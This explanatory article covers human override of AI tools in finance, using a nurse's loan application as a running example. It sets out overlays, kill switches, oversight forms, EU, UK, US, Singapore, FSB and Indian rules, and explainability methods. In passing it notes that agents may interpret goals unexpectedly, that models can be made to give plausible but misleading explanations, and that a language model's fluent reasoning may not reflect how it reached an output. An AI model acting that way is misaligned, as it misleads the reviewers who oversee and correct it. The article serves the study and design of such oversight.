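# Human Override of AI Decisions in Finance

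## What an override is and which financial decisions AI now makes

In finance, an override is a human decision that replaces, changes or sets aside the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) tool. Banks, insurers, brokers and asset managers use these tools to score borrowers, flag fraud, trade and move money. Some tools only advise staff, while others decide by themselves. A newer kind, the AI agent, plans and carries out a series of actions, such as making payments, with limited human input. Any of these tools can be wrong, so firms have to decide who may override them and what happens when someone does.

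A nurse applies to a bank for a £15,000 loan. Using the nurse's credit file and six months of bank statements, the bank's model estimates a 9% probability of default, which is the chance that a borrower fails to repay within a set period, usually a year. The bank lends only up to 6%, so the score implies refusal. But the statements include three months without pay because the nurse was between jobs, and the loan officer has a signed contract for a permanent post that began last week. The contract was not in the model's data, and the officer approves the loan.

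The score and the resulting refusal are the model's output, a term that covers any score, recommendation, decision or action a tool produces. The officer is the reviewer, the person who can accept, change or reject an output, and the officer's approval is the override. The fallback is the process that takes over when someone overrides an AI tool or switches it off, in this case the officer's own reading of the nurse's income, debts and contract. The application may have reached the officer through a referral, which means that the automated process sent the case to a person, perhaps because a gap in pay triggered a rule.

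The model in this example may have worked correctly. A 9% probability of default means that about 91 in 100 applicants with the same data would repay, and the contract is a reason to think that this applicant is a better risk than the rest of that group. If the officer had found a mistyped salary, corrected it and run the model again, there would have been no override, because the second output would stand. Knowing why the score was high also helps the officer. Explainability is how far people can understand how a system gets from its inputs to an output. If the officer can see that the missing pay raised the score, they know that the contract resolves the problem. If they see only the number, they have to guess, and the real cause might be missed card payments, which the contract doesn't explain.

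Firms measure overrides by the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change. The rate depends heavily on which outputs are in the denominator. If a model scores 1,000 applications and officers review 200 of them and change 10, the rate is 1% of all outputs but 5% of reviewed outputs.

### Levels of override

The loan officer changed one decision without changing the model. That works when the officer knows a fact specific to one customer, but it works poorly when the model is wrong about a whole portfolio. For example, a model built when interest rates were low might now underestimate defaults on every mortgage. Correcting each loan separately would be slow, and two officers would correct them differently. The lender's risk managers can instead adjust the model's outputs for the whole portfolio, such as by raising each probability of default by a fifth, so that 5% becomes 6%.

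Bankers call such an adjustment an overlay. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, discusses overlays in its June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The draft counts them among the controls that can compensate for a weak model, and describes such controls as often temporary, used until the firm deals with the underlying fault. An overlay changes thousands of decisions without anyone reviewing individual customers, so if the risk managers misjudge it, their mistake affects as many decisions as the model's did.

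The most drastic override is to stop the system. This makes sense when nobody can trust the outputs, or when harm builds up faster than people can correct it. It also relies on a fallback more than any other override does, because a lender that switches off its model still has applications to decide. One bank in the FSB's draft found serious problems with a machine-learning model during testing, so it postponed further deployment and kept using its existing non-AI model. A firm that has retired its old model and moved its underwriters to other work cannot do that. In October 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, included fallback options in its account of good practice, as The Paypers reported in *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

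### Forms of human oversight

How easily a person can override an AI output depends on their role in the process. In a human-in-the-loop system, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. The FSB gives the example of approving a health insurance claim, where accuracy matters more than speed. In a human-on-the-loop system, the AI acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. For example, a bank's chatbot might answer routine questions alone and alert staff when a customer sounds frustrated.

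In human-in-command oversight, managers decide how much autonomy a system gets and set its limits, but may never see any of its outputs. For an agent that pays invoices, they would choose which accounts it can draw on and set the amount above which a person must approve a payment. The FSB's draft suggests human approval, or authorisation by two people, for agents' transactions above a certain value.

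A kill switch halts a system or cuts its access to markets, accounts or data. A brokerage can use one to disable a trading algorithm that is sending faulty orders. The FSB also uses the term for mechanisms that hand work back to people in stages. Many banks seem to lack a defined kill switch. FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft surveyed 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, and 42% reported having none for AI models that cross preset boundaries, according to IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026). SAS and Microsoft sell AI software to banks, so the figure is best treated as rough.

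Real systems mix these forms, so the label can mislead. A large international bank described in the FSB's draft runs an agent that looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to catch them. Fraud analysts approve every rule before it goes live, which is human-in-the-loop oversight. But the bank processes millions of payments a day, too many for analysts to approve each one that a rule stops or lets through, so this oversight doesn't extend to individual payments.

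The FSB's final text, published on 15 October 2026, went further on agents by advising firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to UA.News' *FSB strengthens recommendations on oversight of agentic AI*. It also dropped the draft's suggestion that firms manage agents as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, as PYMNTS reported in *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). The change matters for oversight because a manager who supervises an agent like a junior colleague will expect the mistakes a person would make and could miss others.

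### Where firms use AI, and how much runs without a person

In lending, AI's role ranges from making the decision to preparing papers for a person who makes it. According to the FSB's draft, several banks let models approve or decline requests for credit cards, car loans and higher credit limits. Other models only give warnings. One regional bank uses models to monitor small-business borrowers for signs of failing cash flow. In 2022, these models identified over 95% of the loans that went bad, at least three months before the businesses had trouble repaying. Other tools prepare papers for a human approver. Another bank used one to cut the time for a preliminary credit proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes.

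Models check for fraud and money laundering by scanning transactions in real time and verifying customers' identities, at volumes that people could not handle unaided. Insurers use AI for claims, underwriting and fraud detection. One large insurer receives about 4,000 requests a month for a quick view of whether it would cover a client. Staff used to take one to three business days to draft an assessment. The insurer's system now does this in about 45 seconds, and the underwriting team reviews the draft. Automated advice services profile customers, plan their investments and rebalance their portfolios. Payment firms use AI mostly to take on new customers and to judge risk from customers' behaviour.

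Computer programs have long placed trading orders under rules that people wrote, and the FSB lists algorithmic and high-frequency trading among current uses of AI. But it found little evidence of generative AI, the kind that produces text and other content, trading fully by itself. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, drawing on the Financial Times, reported in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades on its own.

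Some of the most detailed figures on autonomy come from the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (November 2024), a survey of 118 firms. It found that 55% of the firms' AI uses involved some automated decision-making. The survey classed 24% as semi-autonomous, meaning that the system made a range of decisions itself but left critical or ambiguous ones to people, and 2% as fully autonomous. The report's wording, "24% of those", suggests a share of the 55%, which would be about 13% of all uses, though readers often take it as a share of all uses.

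The survey counted each use once, however many decisions it made. A card-fraud model can make more decisions in an afternoon than a bank's corporate lenders make in a decade. The 2% is therefore a poor guide to the share of financial decisions that no person looked at.

A newer edition, the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), appeared on 26 October 2026. Of 196 firms, 86% used AI, against 75% two years earlier, although the mix of firms and the scope of the questions had changed. The 105 firms that completed the full survey also answered questions about agents, and 80% of them had deployed some. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the breakdown:

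| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The last row, which has received the most press coverage, represents about two firms. It gives a share of firms, while the 2% figure from 2024 was a share of uses. The two numbers match by coincidence, and the match doesn't show that autonomy has stayed the same. The second row deserves more attention. Nearly half of these firms already have agents that can act within fixed rules, and the main way to override such an agent is to change its rules or stop it. Someone first has to notice that an override is needed, yet only around half of the firms reported ongoing monitoring of their AI.

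Firms remain wary of letting agents move money, and no more than 9% expected to use them to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting plans for the coming year. By contrast, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave the agents autonomy, Banking Dive reported. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of autonomy. If acting within fixed rules counts, the UK figure is also far above 2%. In the survey that IT-Online covered, 76% of banks expect autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031.

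### Why firms keep the power to deviate

The most obvious reason for human override is that models make mistakes. A model trained on past data can fail when markets change, and generative AI can produce plausible but false statements. The tool that drafts credit proposals in 15 minutes extracted financial data with just over 80% accuracy, which could leave nearly one item in five wrong for the human approver to catch. Firms are also often poorly placed to foresee such errors. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 77% of firms in the UK survey relied on deep technical understanding for AI systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did for systems they had bought.

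A firm is also responsible for what its AI tools do, even when it cannot change their output. Four UK regulators, including the FCA, stated on 30 October 2026 that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it (Legal 500, *AI In Financial Services*, 2026). Their statement concerned personal agents that act for consumers, but the principle applies generally in financial regulation.

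Customers also have rights against the firm, which in some places include a right to a human decision. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority requires banks that use generative AI with customers to let those customers opt out or ask for human intervention, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *About AI In Financial Services* (2026). The FSB's draft uses "contestability" to mean the ways people can appeal against an output, such as the refusal of a loan, and obtain redress. For an appeal to be of much use, someone at the bank must have the power to reverse the refusal.

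People make mistakes too, so it takes evidence to show whether their overrides improve on the model. Some reviewers change outputs that were right. Others fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The FSB lists the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight as a common misconception. In its draft, the FSB asks that reviewers have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. If any of these is missing, a firm may have only nominal oversight, meaning review that exists on paper but cannot or does not change outcomes. Incentives can also push a reviewer towards a bad override. For example, a loan officer who is behind on the month's lending target has a reason not to call the hospital to check whether the nurse's contract is forged.

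## Which laws and supervisors require the power to deviate

Some laws require financial firms to be able to override an AI tool, but hardly any specify when they should. Supervisors in several countries have described what that ability takes. These texts vary widely in legal force. The EU's AI Act is binding and carries fines, though its duties for lenders don't start until December 2027. UK law already binds firms, but through general rules about how they treat customers and who is accountable for failures. Supervisors in the US and Singapore rely mostly on guidance, which a bank can depart from without breaking the law. The FSB's sound practices and a committee report for the Reserve Bank of India are non-binding statements of principle.

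Some narrower laws also apply. EU capital rules regulate how banks override credit ratings. Data protection and consumer credit laws give customers rights when a machine makes a decision about them, and trading rules require firms to be able to halt their algorithms.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The two financial uses on the list are evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons, including by credit score, and assessing risks and setting prices for natural persons in life and health insurance. A natural person is a human being rather than a company, so a model that scores a nurse for a loan is high-risk, while one that scores a manufacturer is not. According to Risktemplate (2026), a compliance vendor's site, the credit category also covers scores built from rent payments or phone bills and scores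 that a lender buys from a supplier. That seems right, because the category depends on what the system is for, not on where its data come from.

The credit category expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud. According to the Act's preamble, systems that calculate the capital a bank or insurer must hold should not count as high-risk either. Trading, investment advice, car insurance and lending to companies aren't on the high-risk list. A listed system can also be exempt if it only does a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting documents. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, as credit scoring systems nearly always do.

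The Act's oversight duties don't apply to a bank's fraud model, even though it can freeze the account that the nurse's wages go into, which may hurt the nurse sooner and more than a refused loan would. There are practical reasons to treat fraud checks differently, since they have to work in seconds and a bank can't explain every one of them without helping fraudsters. But those reasons only justify delaying the review of a frozen account until after the event, and the customer should still have a reviewer.

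Article 14 places duties on the provider of a high-risk system, the company that develops the system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. It must also supply the system in a way that enables those people to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

Reviewers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies. A loan officer who knows that a model was trained mostly on people in steady work will be careful with its score for someone who has recently been between jobs. Reviewers must be able to remain aware of automation bias. This duty is weaker than it may sound, because a reviewer can be aware of a bias without resisting it, and no designer could guarantee resistance. A provider might meet the duty with a warning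 in the manual, though a screen on which the officer records a view before seeing the score would probably help more. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools are available. A clear label, for example, might prevent an officer from misreading a 9% probability of default as a loss of 9% of the loan.

A reviewer must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Not using the system would mean deciding the nurse's application without a score. Disregarding the output would mean seeing the 9% and giving it no weight. Reversal matters when the output has already taken effect, for example when the system has sent the refusal. It can be hard to build because the bank's other systems may already have acted on the refusal. The words "in any particular situation" also seem to rule out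 software that lets an officer depart from the score only for reasons on a drop-down list, since an unusual case may not fit any of them.

Finally, reviewers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar means, so that it halts in a safe state. The Act doesn't explain what a safe state is for a lender. A sensible reading is that applications wait for a person, since a system that refused everyone when switched off would hardly be safe.

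Article 26 covers the deployer, the firm that uses the system, such as a bank. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. It needs a fallback to suspend use in an orderly way.

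Article 14 of the EU AI Act governs how the provider designs a system for human oversight, and Article 26 governs how the deployer staffs that oversight, so oversight can fail on either side. Suppose a software house sells a lender a scoring tool that lets an officer reverse any refusal with two clicks. If the lender allows only its head of credit to do this, and the head of credit has time for ten cases a month, oversight fails because of staffing even though the design is sound. A lender with well-trained officers can still fail because of design if the tool it bought sends refusals straight to customers and cannot recall them. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both provider and deployer, so it is responsible for both the design and the staffing.

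The Act also applies to firms outside the EU when someone uses the system's output in the EU, as when a New York lender scores a borrower in Paris. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Lenders were originally due to comply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, a category that generally includes credit-scoring and insurance-pricing tools. Systems that form safety components of regulated products have until 2 August 2028, but few of those belong to banks. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, the Parliament voted for the change by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, so that technical standards and other support would be ready first.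 The 2024 Act also exempts systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A lender that installs a model before the deadline and then leaves it alone could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years. This gives lenders a reason not to update their models, even though a model that nobody updates is more likely to go wrong as the economy changes.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes common standards for bank supervision, compared the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems with banking and payments law and published its findings in November 2025. It found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines, though it expected banks might have to do some work to fit the two sets of rules together. The EBA's guidelines on loan origination already call for procedures to override automated credit models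 and to escalate difficult cases.

The Act avoids some duplication. A bank that complies with the internal governance rules in financial services law counts as having met the duty to monitor its AI systems, and it can keep the systems' logs with its existing records. The Act makes no such allowance for staffing, so even a bank with excellent governance documents must put competent people with real authority in charge of oversight.

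### UK law and the accountable manager

UK financial regulation has no counterpart to Article 14. The FCA relies on rules that apply whether or not a firm uses AI. Under the Consumer Duty, firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Under the senior managers regime, the FCA can take action against a named executive if the firm breaks a rule in that executive's area and the executive failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' soundness, also expects a named senior manager to take overall responsibility for model risk at banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements.

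Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told Parliament's Treasury Committee on 13 October 2026 that the regulator was not asking for new powers over AI for now, Legal 500 reported. Six days later the FCA published its observations of good and poor practice. They cover tools that a firm built, bought or found embedded in another product, and tools that only support staff decisions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The examples are illustrations, and a firm doesn't break a rule merely by departing from them.

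Nobody has explicitly told UK firms to build in a way to stop their AI models, but the power to deviate follows from their duty to prevent harm. If a lending model wrongly refused a whole class of customers for months, and the responsible manager had no way to correct or halt it, that manager would struggle to show that they had taken reasonable steps. The same reasoning covers fraud checks, to which Article 14 doesn't apply. However, a firm may find out what was reasonable only after something has gone wrong.

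According to Legal 500, the FCA will also apply its current incident-reporting rules to serious AI failures and near-misses. An override could be the first sign of a failure or near-miss. If an analyst stops a batch of faulty payments before they leave the bank, customers lose nothing, but the firm may have to report a near-miss.

### Guidance in the US and Singapore

In April 2026, the US Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on how banks develop, validate, monitor and govern ordinary quantitative models. The guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13, replaced guidance on model risk from 2011. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for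 not following it, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). In November, one of the agencies issued a framework for generative AI and agents.

The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the April text because they considered it novel and fast-changing, and said they would ask for views on it. They also defined "model" to exclude processes that only follow fixed rules. An agent that pays invoices under fixed rules was therefore out of scope on both grounds. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, complained that bankers would have to sort out the risks of agents for themselves. It pointed out that US lawsuits related to generative AI had grown by 978% between 2021 and 2025, though presumably from a very small number.

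The OCC filled much of the gap on 4 November with a framework for "Super Intelligence", the term federal agencies now use for AI. It covers national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). The framework mainly concerns generative and agentic systems, while the April guidance continues to apply to conventional models. A lender that uses a statistical scorecard and an AI agent that chases late payments would have to consult both documents.

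The November framework is not binding. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that the OCC wrote it for its examiners, set no new requirements in it and stated that it does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners may still refer to it during an examination, and they will probably have reason to. The OCC and the Federal Reserve now bring up AI in every routine examination but have not ordered banks to adopt particular practices, according to Tolomia (2026), who drew on a Reuters report.

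Under the framework, controls should depend on what happens if a system fails, not on how advanced it is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Examiners can sort uses into four tiers by considering, among other things, how serious and reversible a decision is, how much autonomy the system has, how sensitive its data are, and whether anyone can trace the reasons for an output. The tiers range from Tier 1, for critical uses in which a system has significant autonomy and could affect customers or the bank's money, to Tier 4, for tools under human control that expose no customer or financial data.

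The OCC puts real-time credit decisions in Tier 1 and AI-assisted underwriting in Tier 2, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). The same loan could therefore fall in either tier, depending on whether the system or an officer makes the decision. But the officer's presence only lowers the risk if the officer is really deciding. If a bank describes its system as assisted underwriting but its staff accept whatever the system recommends, the system is in effect Tier 1.

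The National Law Review reported that, under the OCC's test, a real reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate what the system does and to reject, modify or halt it, and that just clicking a button to approve is not necessarily enough. For the nurse's loan, expertise means the officer can read bank statements and judge an employment contract. Information means the officer sees the contract and the main reasons for the score. Authority means the officer's approval stands without a signature from a superior who always says no. Capacity is mostly time. An officer with 400 approvals to get through in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is not enough to read the contract.

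Time to intervene matters just as much when the system acts alone and a person only monitors it. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), oversight may be undermined by monitoring that leaves too little time to intervene or by a high volume of approvals. If a payment settles in ten seconds and the alert reaches an analyst after a minute, the analyst can only stop later payments. For agents, the OCC therefore also points to automatic limits and kill switches.

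The OCC views fraud differently from the EU. Greenberg Traurig lists systems that release fraud holds, which let a suspicious payment go ahead, among the uses that examiners may look at more closely. The EU's high-risk list is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights, whereas a bank supervisor also worries about money leaving the bank. A bank that operates in both the US and the EU therefore can't rely on the EU list alone to identify which systems need careful reviewers.

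Singapore also relies on guidance. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions. Firms would apply controls, including human oversight, during an AI system's life, and would have 12 months to adjust once the guidelines were final. Departing from MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS can count it against a firm when assessing the firm's risk. MAS had already issued principles in 2018 under which customers should be able to appeal against AI decisions about them.

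### The FSB and India

Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of MAS, led the work on the FSB's sound practices (FSB, 2026). The practices have less force than MAS's guidelines. Under the FSB's charter its decisions are not binding, and in the June draft it called the 12 practices a menu and said they were not meant as an international standard. But it "strongly" encouraged boards and senior managers to consult them. The FSB coordinates the authorities that write and enforce the rules, and Skadden expects the practices to influence how supervisors treat firms that operate in several countries (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026).

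Practice 10 of the FSB's draft, on human oversight, sets the standard of ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and much of the rest of it is advice on meeting that standard. It advises firms to reward reviewers for the quality of their oversight decisions and to check whether the oversight works. It also advises having staff who did not design a system monitor it once it is in use, because designers may be slow to see the faults in their own work. Before buying a system, a firm should check whether its own staff will be able to oversee it, which is the buyer's counterpart to Article 14.

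InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reported that oversight in the final version of 15 October 2026 still varies with the importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use. The FSB was firmer on agents, for which it recommends triggers for human approval and now considers more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. PYMNTS reported that the FSB added that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when the agent gains new tools or receives new prompts. A trigger may therefore become unsuitable within months. For instance, if a bank gives its invoice agent access to foreign-currency accounts, a limit set for domestic payments may no longer catch the payments that need human approval.

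In August 2025, a committee appointed by the Reserve Bank of India published a framework for responsible AI with seven principles, which it calls sutras. Under "People First", AI should support human decision-making but defer to human judgement. The committee also recommended strict governance before a firm lets an autonomous system act in financial decisions, with human oversight especially for medium- and high-risk uses. These recommendations don't bind banks unless the Reserve Bank turns them into directions. The "People First" principle goes further than anything in Article 14 or the OCC's framework, under which a person must be able to prevail over the system. It comes closer to presuming that the person should prevail, which assumes that the person is more often right and needs separate evidence.

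### How much the rules should prescribe

The industry would rather have supervisors set goals and leave the methods to firms. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), a trade body for large banks and other capital-markets firms, generally supported the FSB's draft in its response of 21 July. It particularly welcomed the focus on outcomes and the freedom to adapt firms' existing processes. It also urged the FSB to coordinate with other standard-setters so that firms don't face different rules in different places.

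The objection to prescriptive rules has some force because finance uses AI in such different ways. Requiring a person to approve every output would suit mortgages but halt card payments, and a rule loose enough for card payments would do little for mortgages. Detailed rules also become outdated quickly, as the agencies' decision to leave AI agents out of their April guidance suggests.

Regulators have largely accepted that firms need flexibility in their methods. The FSB disclaimed any prescriptive approach, the OCC attached no fixed controls to its tiers, and the FCA told firms that no single approach fits all. Even Article 14, the most detailed of these texts, applies only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. But regulators have not accepted that this flexibility reduces a firm's responsibility. The OCC holds a bank accountable for a tool it bought, including one that its vendor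 built on another company's AI, and the FSB made its advice on agents stricter after the consultation.

Flexibility has drawbacks for firms too. American Banker complained that bankers had too little guidance, and the FCA published its examples after the Treasury Committee pressed it to act. Flexibility also makes evasion easier. Under the FSB's advice, a firm chooses the triggers that make an agent seek approval. A bank whose largest invoice is £200,000 could set the trigger at £1 million and truthfully report that it has a trigger, even though no invoice would reach it.

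### A usable power, not a quota of overrides

None of these texts sets a minimum number of overrides or a target override rate. Article 14 also does not require a person to approve each credit decision. It does generally require at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it when certain systems identify a person remotely from biometric data, such as a face. The EU's legislators did not extend this requirement to lending. A lender can automate most of its decisions and still comply with Article 14, provided that competent people can step in and change the result.

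A quota would be a poor substitute for the power to override. If a bank told its officers to override 5% of scores, an officer who found only two errors in 100 cases would have to override three correct scores as well. Supervisors have instead treated overrides as evidence to investigate. In their 2011 guidance, the US agencies told banks to track overrides and warned that a model often needed revision if the override rate was high or if overrides consistently improved on the model. The FSB's draft recommends investigating both reviewers who always approve an agent's recommendations and reviewers who override them so often that the agent must have the wrong objective.

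A low override rate is ambiguous. If officers review 200 referrals and change none, the model may have been right every time, or the officers may not have looked. To tell which, a bank has to check whether officers can override the model in practice. This includes whether the officer can see the nurse's contract, whether the software accepts an approval above the limit, and whether the money then reaches the nurse or another system cancels the loan overnight because the score still implies refusal.

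The three most specific standards overlap, but they are not the same:

| Standard | Force | What the people overseeing the system need |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Competence, training, authority and support |
| OCC framework | Resource for examiners | Expertise, information, authority and capacity |
| FSB draft, Practice 10 | Voluntary | Ability, authority and incentive |

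All of these texts include authority and some form of skill, but only the FSB's draft includes incentive. A bank could provide the first two and neglect the third. For example, an officer may lose a bonus whenever a loan they approved against the model goes bad, but hear nothing when a good applicant is turned away. Even with the training, contract, time and right to approve the nurse's loan, that officer will be inclined to let the refusal stand.

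## When an output is hard to interpret or inconsistent

The officer who approved the nurse's loan had a fact that the model lacked. Reviewers often have only a doubt about the output itself. There may be no one who can explain the score, or the stated reasons may not match the file. The tool may have given a different answer yesterday, or its training data may include no applicant like this one. These problems have different causes, although people lump them together as the "black box" problem, and a check that exposes one can miss another. For example, running a tool ten times will reveal an unstable answer but not one that is consistently wrong.

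### How to explain one score

An explanation can describe a whole model or a single output. In the FSB's draft, a global explanation of a credit model gives the main drivers of scores across all borrowers, and a local explanation gives the main drivers for one borrower. The two can look quite different. A gap in pay may carry little weight in a lender's global explanation because few applicants have one, and still be the main reason for the nurse's 9%. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, associates global explanations with the needs of developers, validators and regulators, and local ones with those of customers.

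Some models are simple enough to read directly. With a small decision tree, an officer can follow the nurse's data from branch to branch. More complex models need a separate method to explain the output afterwards. A common one is feature attribution, which divides a score among the inputs. Its best-known version, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), uses a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members.

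Suppose the model gives 4% to a reference applicant with steady pay and low card balances. The nurse differs in having a three-month gap in pay and high card balances, and scores 9%. To divide the extra five points between the gap and the balances, the software scores two hypothetical applicants. One has only the gap and scores 7%, while the other has only the high balances and scores 5%. The gap therefore adds three points if the software introduces it first (from 4% to 7%) and four if it comes after the balances (from 5% to 9%). Its SHAP value is the average, 3.5 points. The balances add one point if they come first and two if they come second, so their value is 1.5. Together, the two values account for the full five points.

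With more inputs, the value assigned to each is its average contribution across every order in which the software could add them. Twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, so the software often has to estimate this average.

Another method, LIME, makes many small changes to the nurse's data, reruns the model on each version and fits a simpler model to the results. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Without the gap, the nurse would score 5%, within the bank's 6% limit. With low card balances but the same gap, the nurse would score 7%, and the bank would still refuse. The counterfactual explanation is the most useful form for the loan officer because the officer's new evidence concerns only the gap.

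### When the explanation conflicts with the facts or with another explanation

An attribution depends on the choice of reference applicant. If the software compares the nurse with someone who also has a gap in pay, the starting score is 7%, the card balances account for the remaining two points, and the gap no longer contributes. Both calculations are correct, but the first explains why the nurse scores worse than a typical borrower, and the second explains why the nurse scores worse than other people between jobs. An officer who sees only a bar chart headed "main reasons" may not know which comparison produced it.

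Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list more serious limits. An explanation may not reflect how the model reached its output, and a small change in the data can produce a very different explanation. There is no accepted standard for judging whether an explanation is correct or complete. Researchers have shown that someone can manipulate a black-box model to produce plausible but misleading explanations. The FSB notes in its draft that some explanation methods rely on additional models, which can also have faults. It advises firms not to depend on a single method and, where appropriate, to combine two or more.

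A reviewer can detect a conflict by comparing the explanation with the applicant's file. Suppose the explanation lists missed card payments, but the applicant's statements show every payment on time. The reviewer should check the inputs first, since the lender may have attached someone else's credit record to the application. If the record is right, an analyst can test the model by changing the number of missed payments and scoring the file again. If the score doesn't change, the explanation is probably wrong, although two inputs that carry the same information can hide each other's effect when only one of them changes.

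A conflict between two explanation methods matters only if it affects the decision. If one method ranks the gap in pay first and the other ranks the card balances first, the officer can't tell whether the contract removes the cause of the high score. The officer could ask for recent card statements or refer the file to a senior underwriter with both explanations attached, but shouldn't just pick whichever explanation is more convenient. If explanations repeatedly contradict the files, the firm should stop showing them to reviewers until it has found the fault, because a wrong explanation can mislead an officer more than a missing one. If the fault is in the model, the firm should withdraw the model too.

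Large language models pose a further problem because they can explain their recommendations in fluent prose. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, this reasoning may resemble a person's without reflecting how the model reached its conclusion. A persuasive paragraph about the nurse's income is therefore poor evidence that income drove the recommendation.

Even when an output is hard to interpret or inconsistent, a reviewer can check whether its claims are true. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) treats this as a separate test of whether the evidence the system had in that run supports each claim. The test is harder than searching for matching numbers. For the claim that an account exceeded its limit, finding the balance and the limit in the file doesn't show that the balance was higher, or that the two figures come from the same date.

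### When nobody can say why the output arose

A firm can detect this problem by asking whether anyone, including the supplier, can give the main reasons for a particular output. Many firms would struggle to get those reasons, especially for systems they bought. Part of the difficulty is that people can follow only about seven rules at once, according to one theory that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite. Even a complete written account of a model with thousands of interacting parameters would be useless to a loan officer.

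The FSB's draft advises firms to choose a more explainable model where it performs about as well as a complex one. Where explainability remains limited, they should apply compensating controls. The final version kept this advice, according to InfoCom. The draft lists six kinds of control:

| Compensating control | How a lender might apply it to an opaque credit model |
|---|---|
| Guardrails, such as stricter limits on use | Use the model only for loans under £5,000 |
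| Benchmarking or a challenger model | Score each application with an older model as well and investigate large differences |
| Sensitivity and stress testing | Raise every applicant's debts by a fifth and check that the scores respond sensibly |
| Stronger data governance | Trace each input to its source |
| More extensive validation and testing | Test the model on borrowers whom its developers never used |
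| More human oversight | Have officers examine a larger share of outputs after launch |

These controls rely on evidence about the results instead of knowledge of the reasons. That is often an acceptable trade-off for the bank, but none of the six gives the nurse a reason for a refusal. Under the draft, if the controls can't reduce the risk to a level the firm accepts, the firm should consider a more explainable system or one without AI, even if that system performs worse.

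The draft says that better predictions may justify using a less explainable model in certain fraud uses, while credit decisions and insurance underwriting may need greater explainability because they can affect customers heavily. Another good reason for the distinction is that a bank can measure an opaque fraud model's accuracy fairly directly. It often learns within days whether a blocked payment was fraudulent, because it can ask the customer. A loan may take years to go bad, and a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The case for accepting an opaque fraud model is weaker when the model leads the bank to keep an account frozen for weeks.

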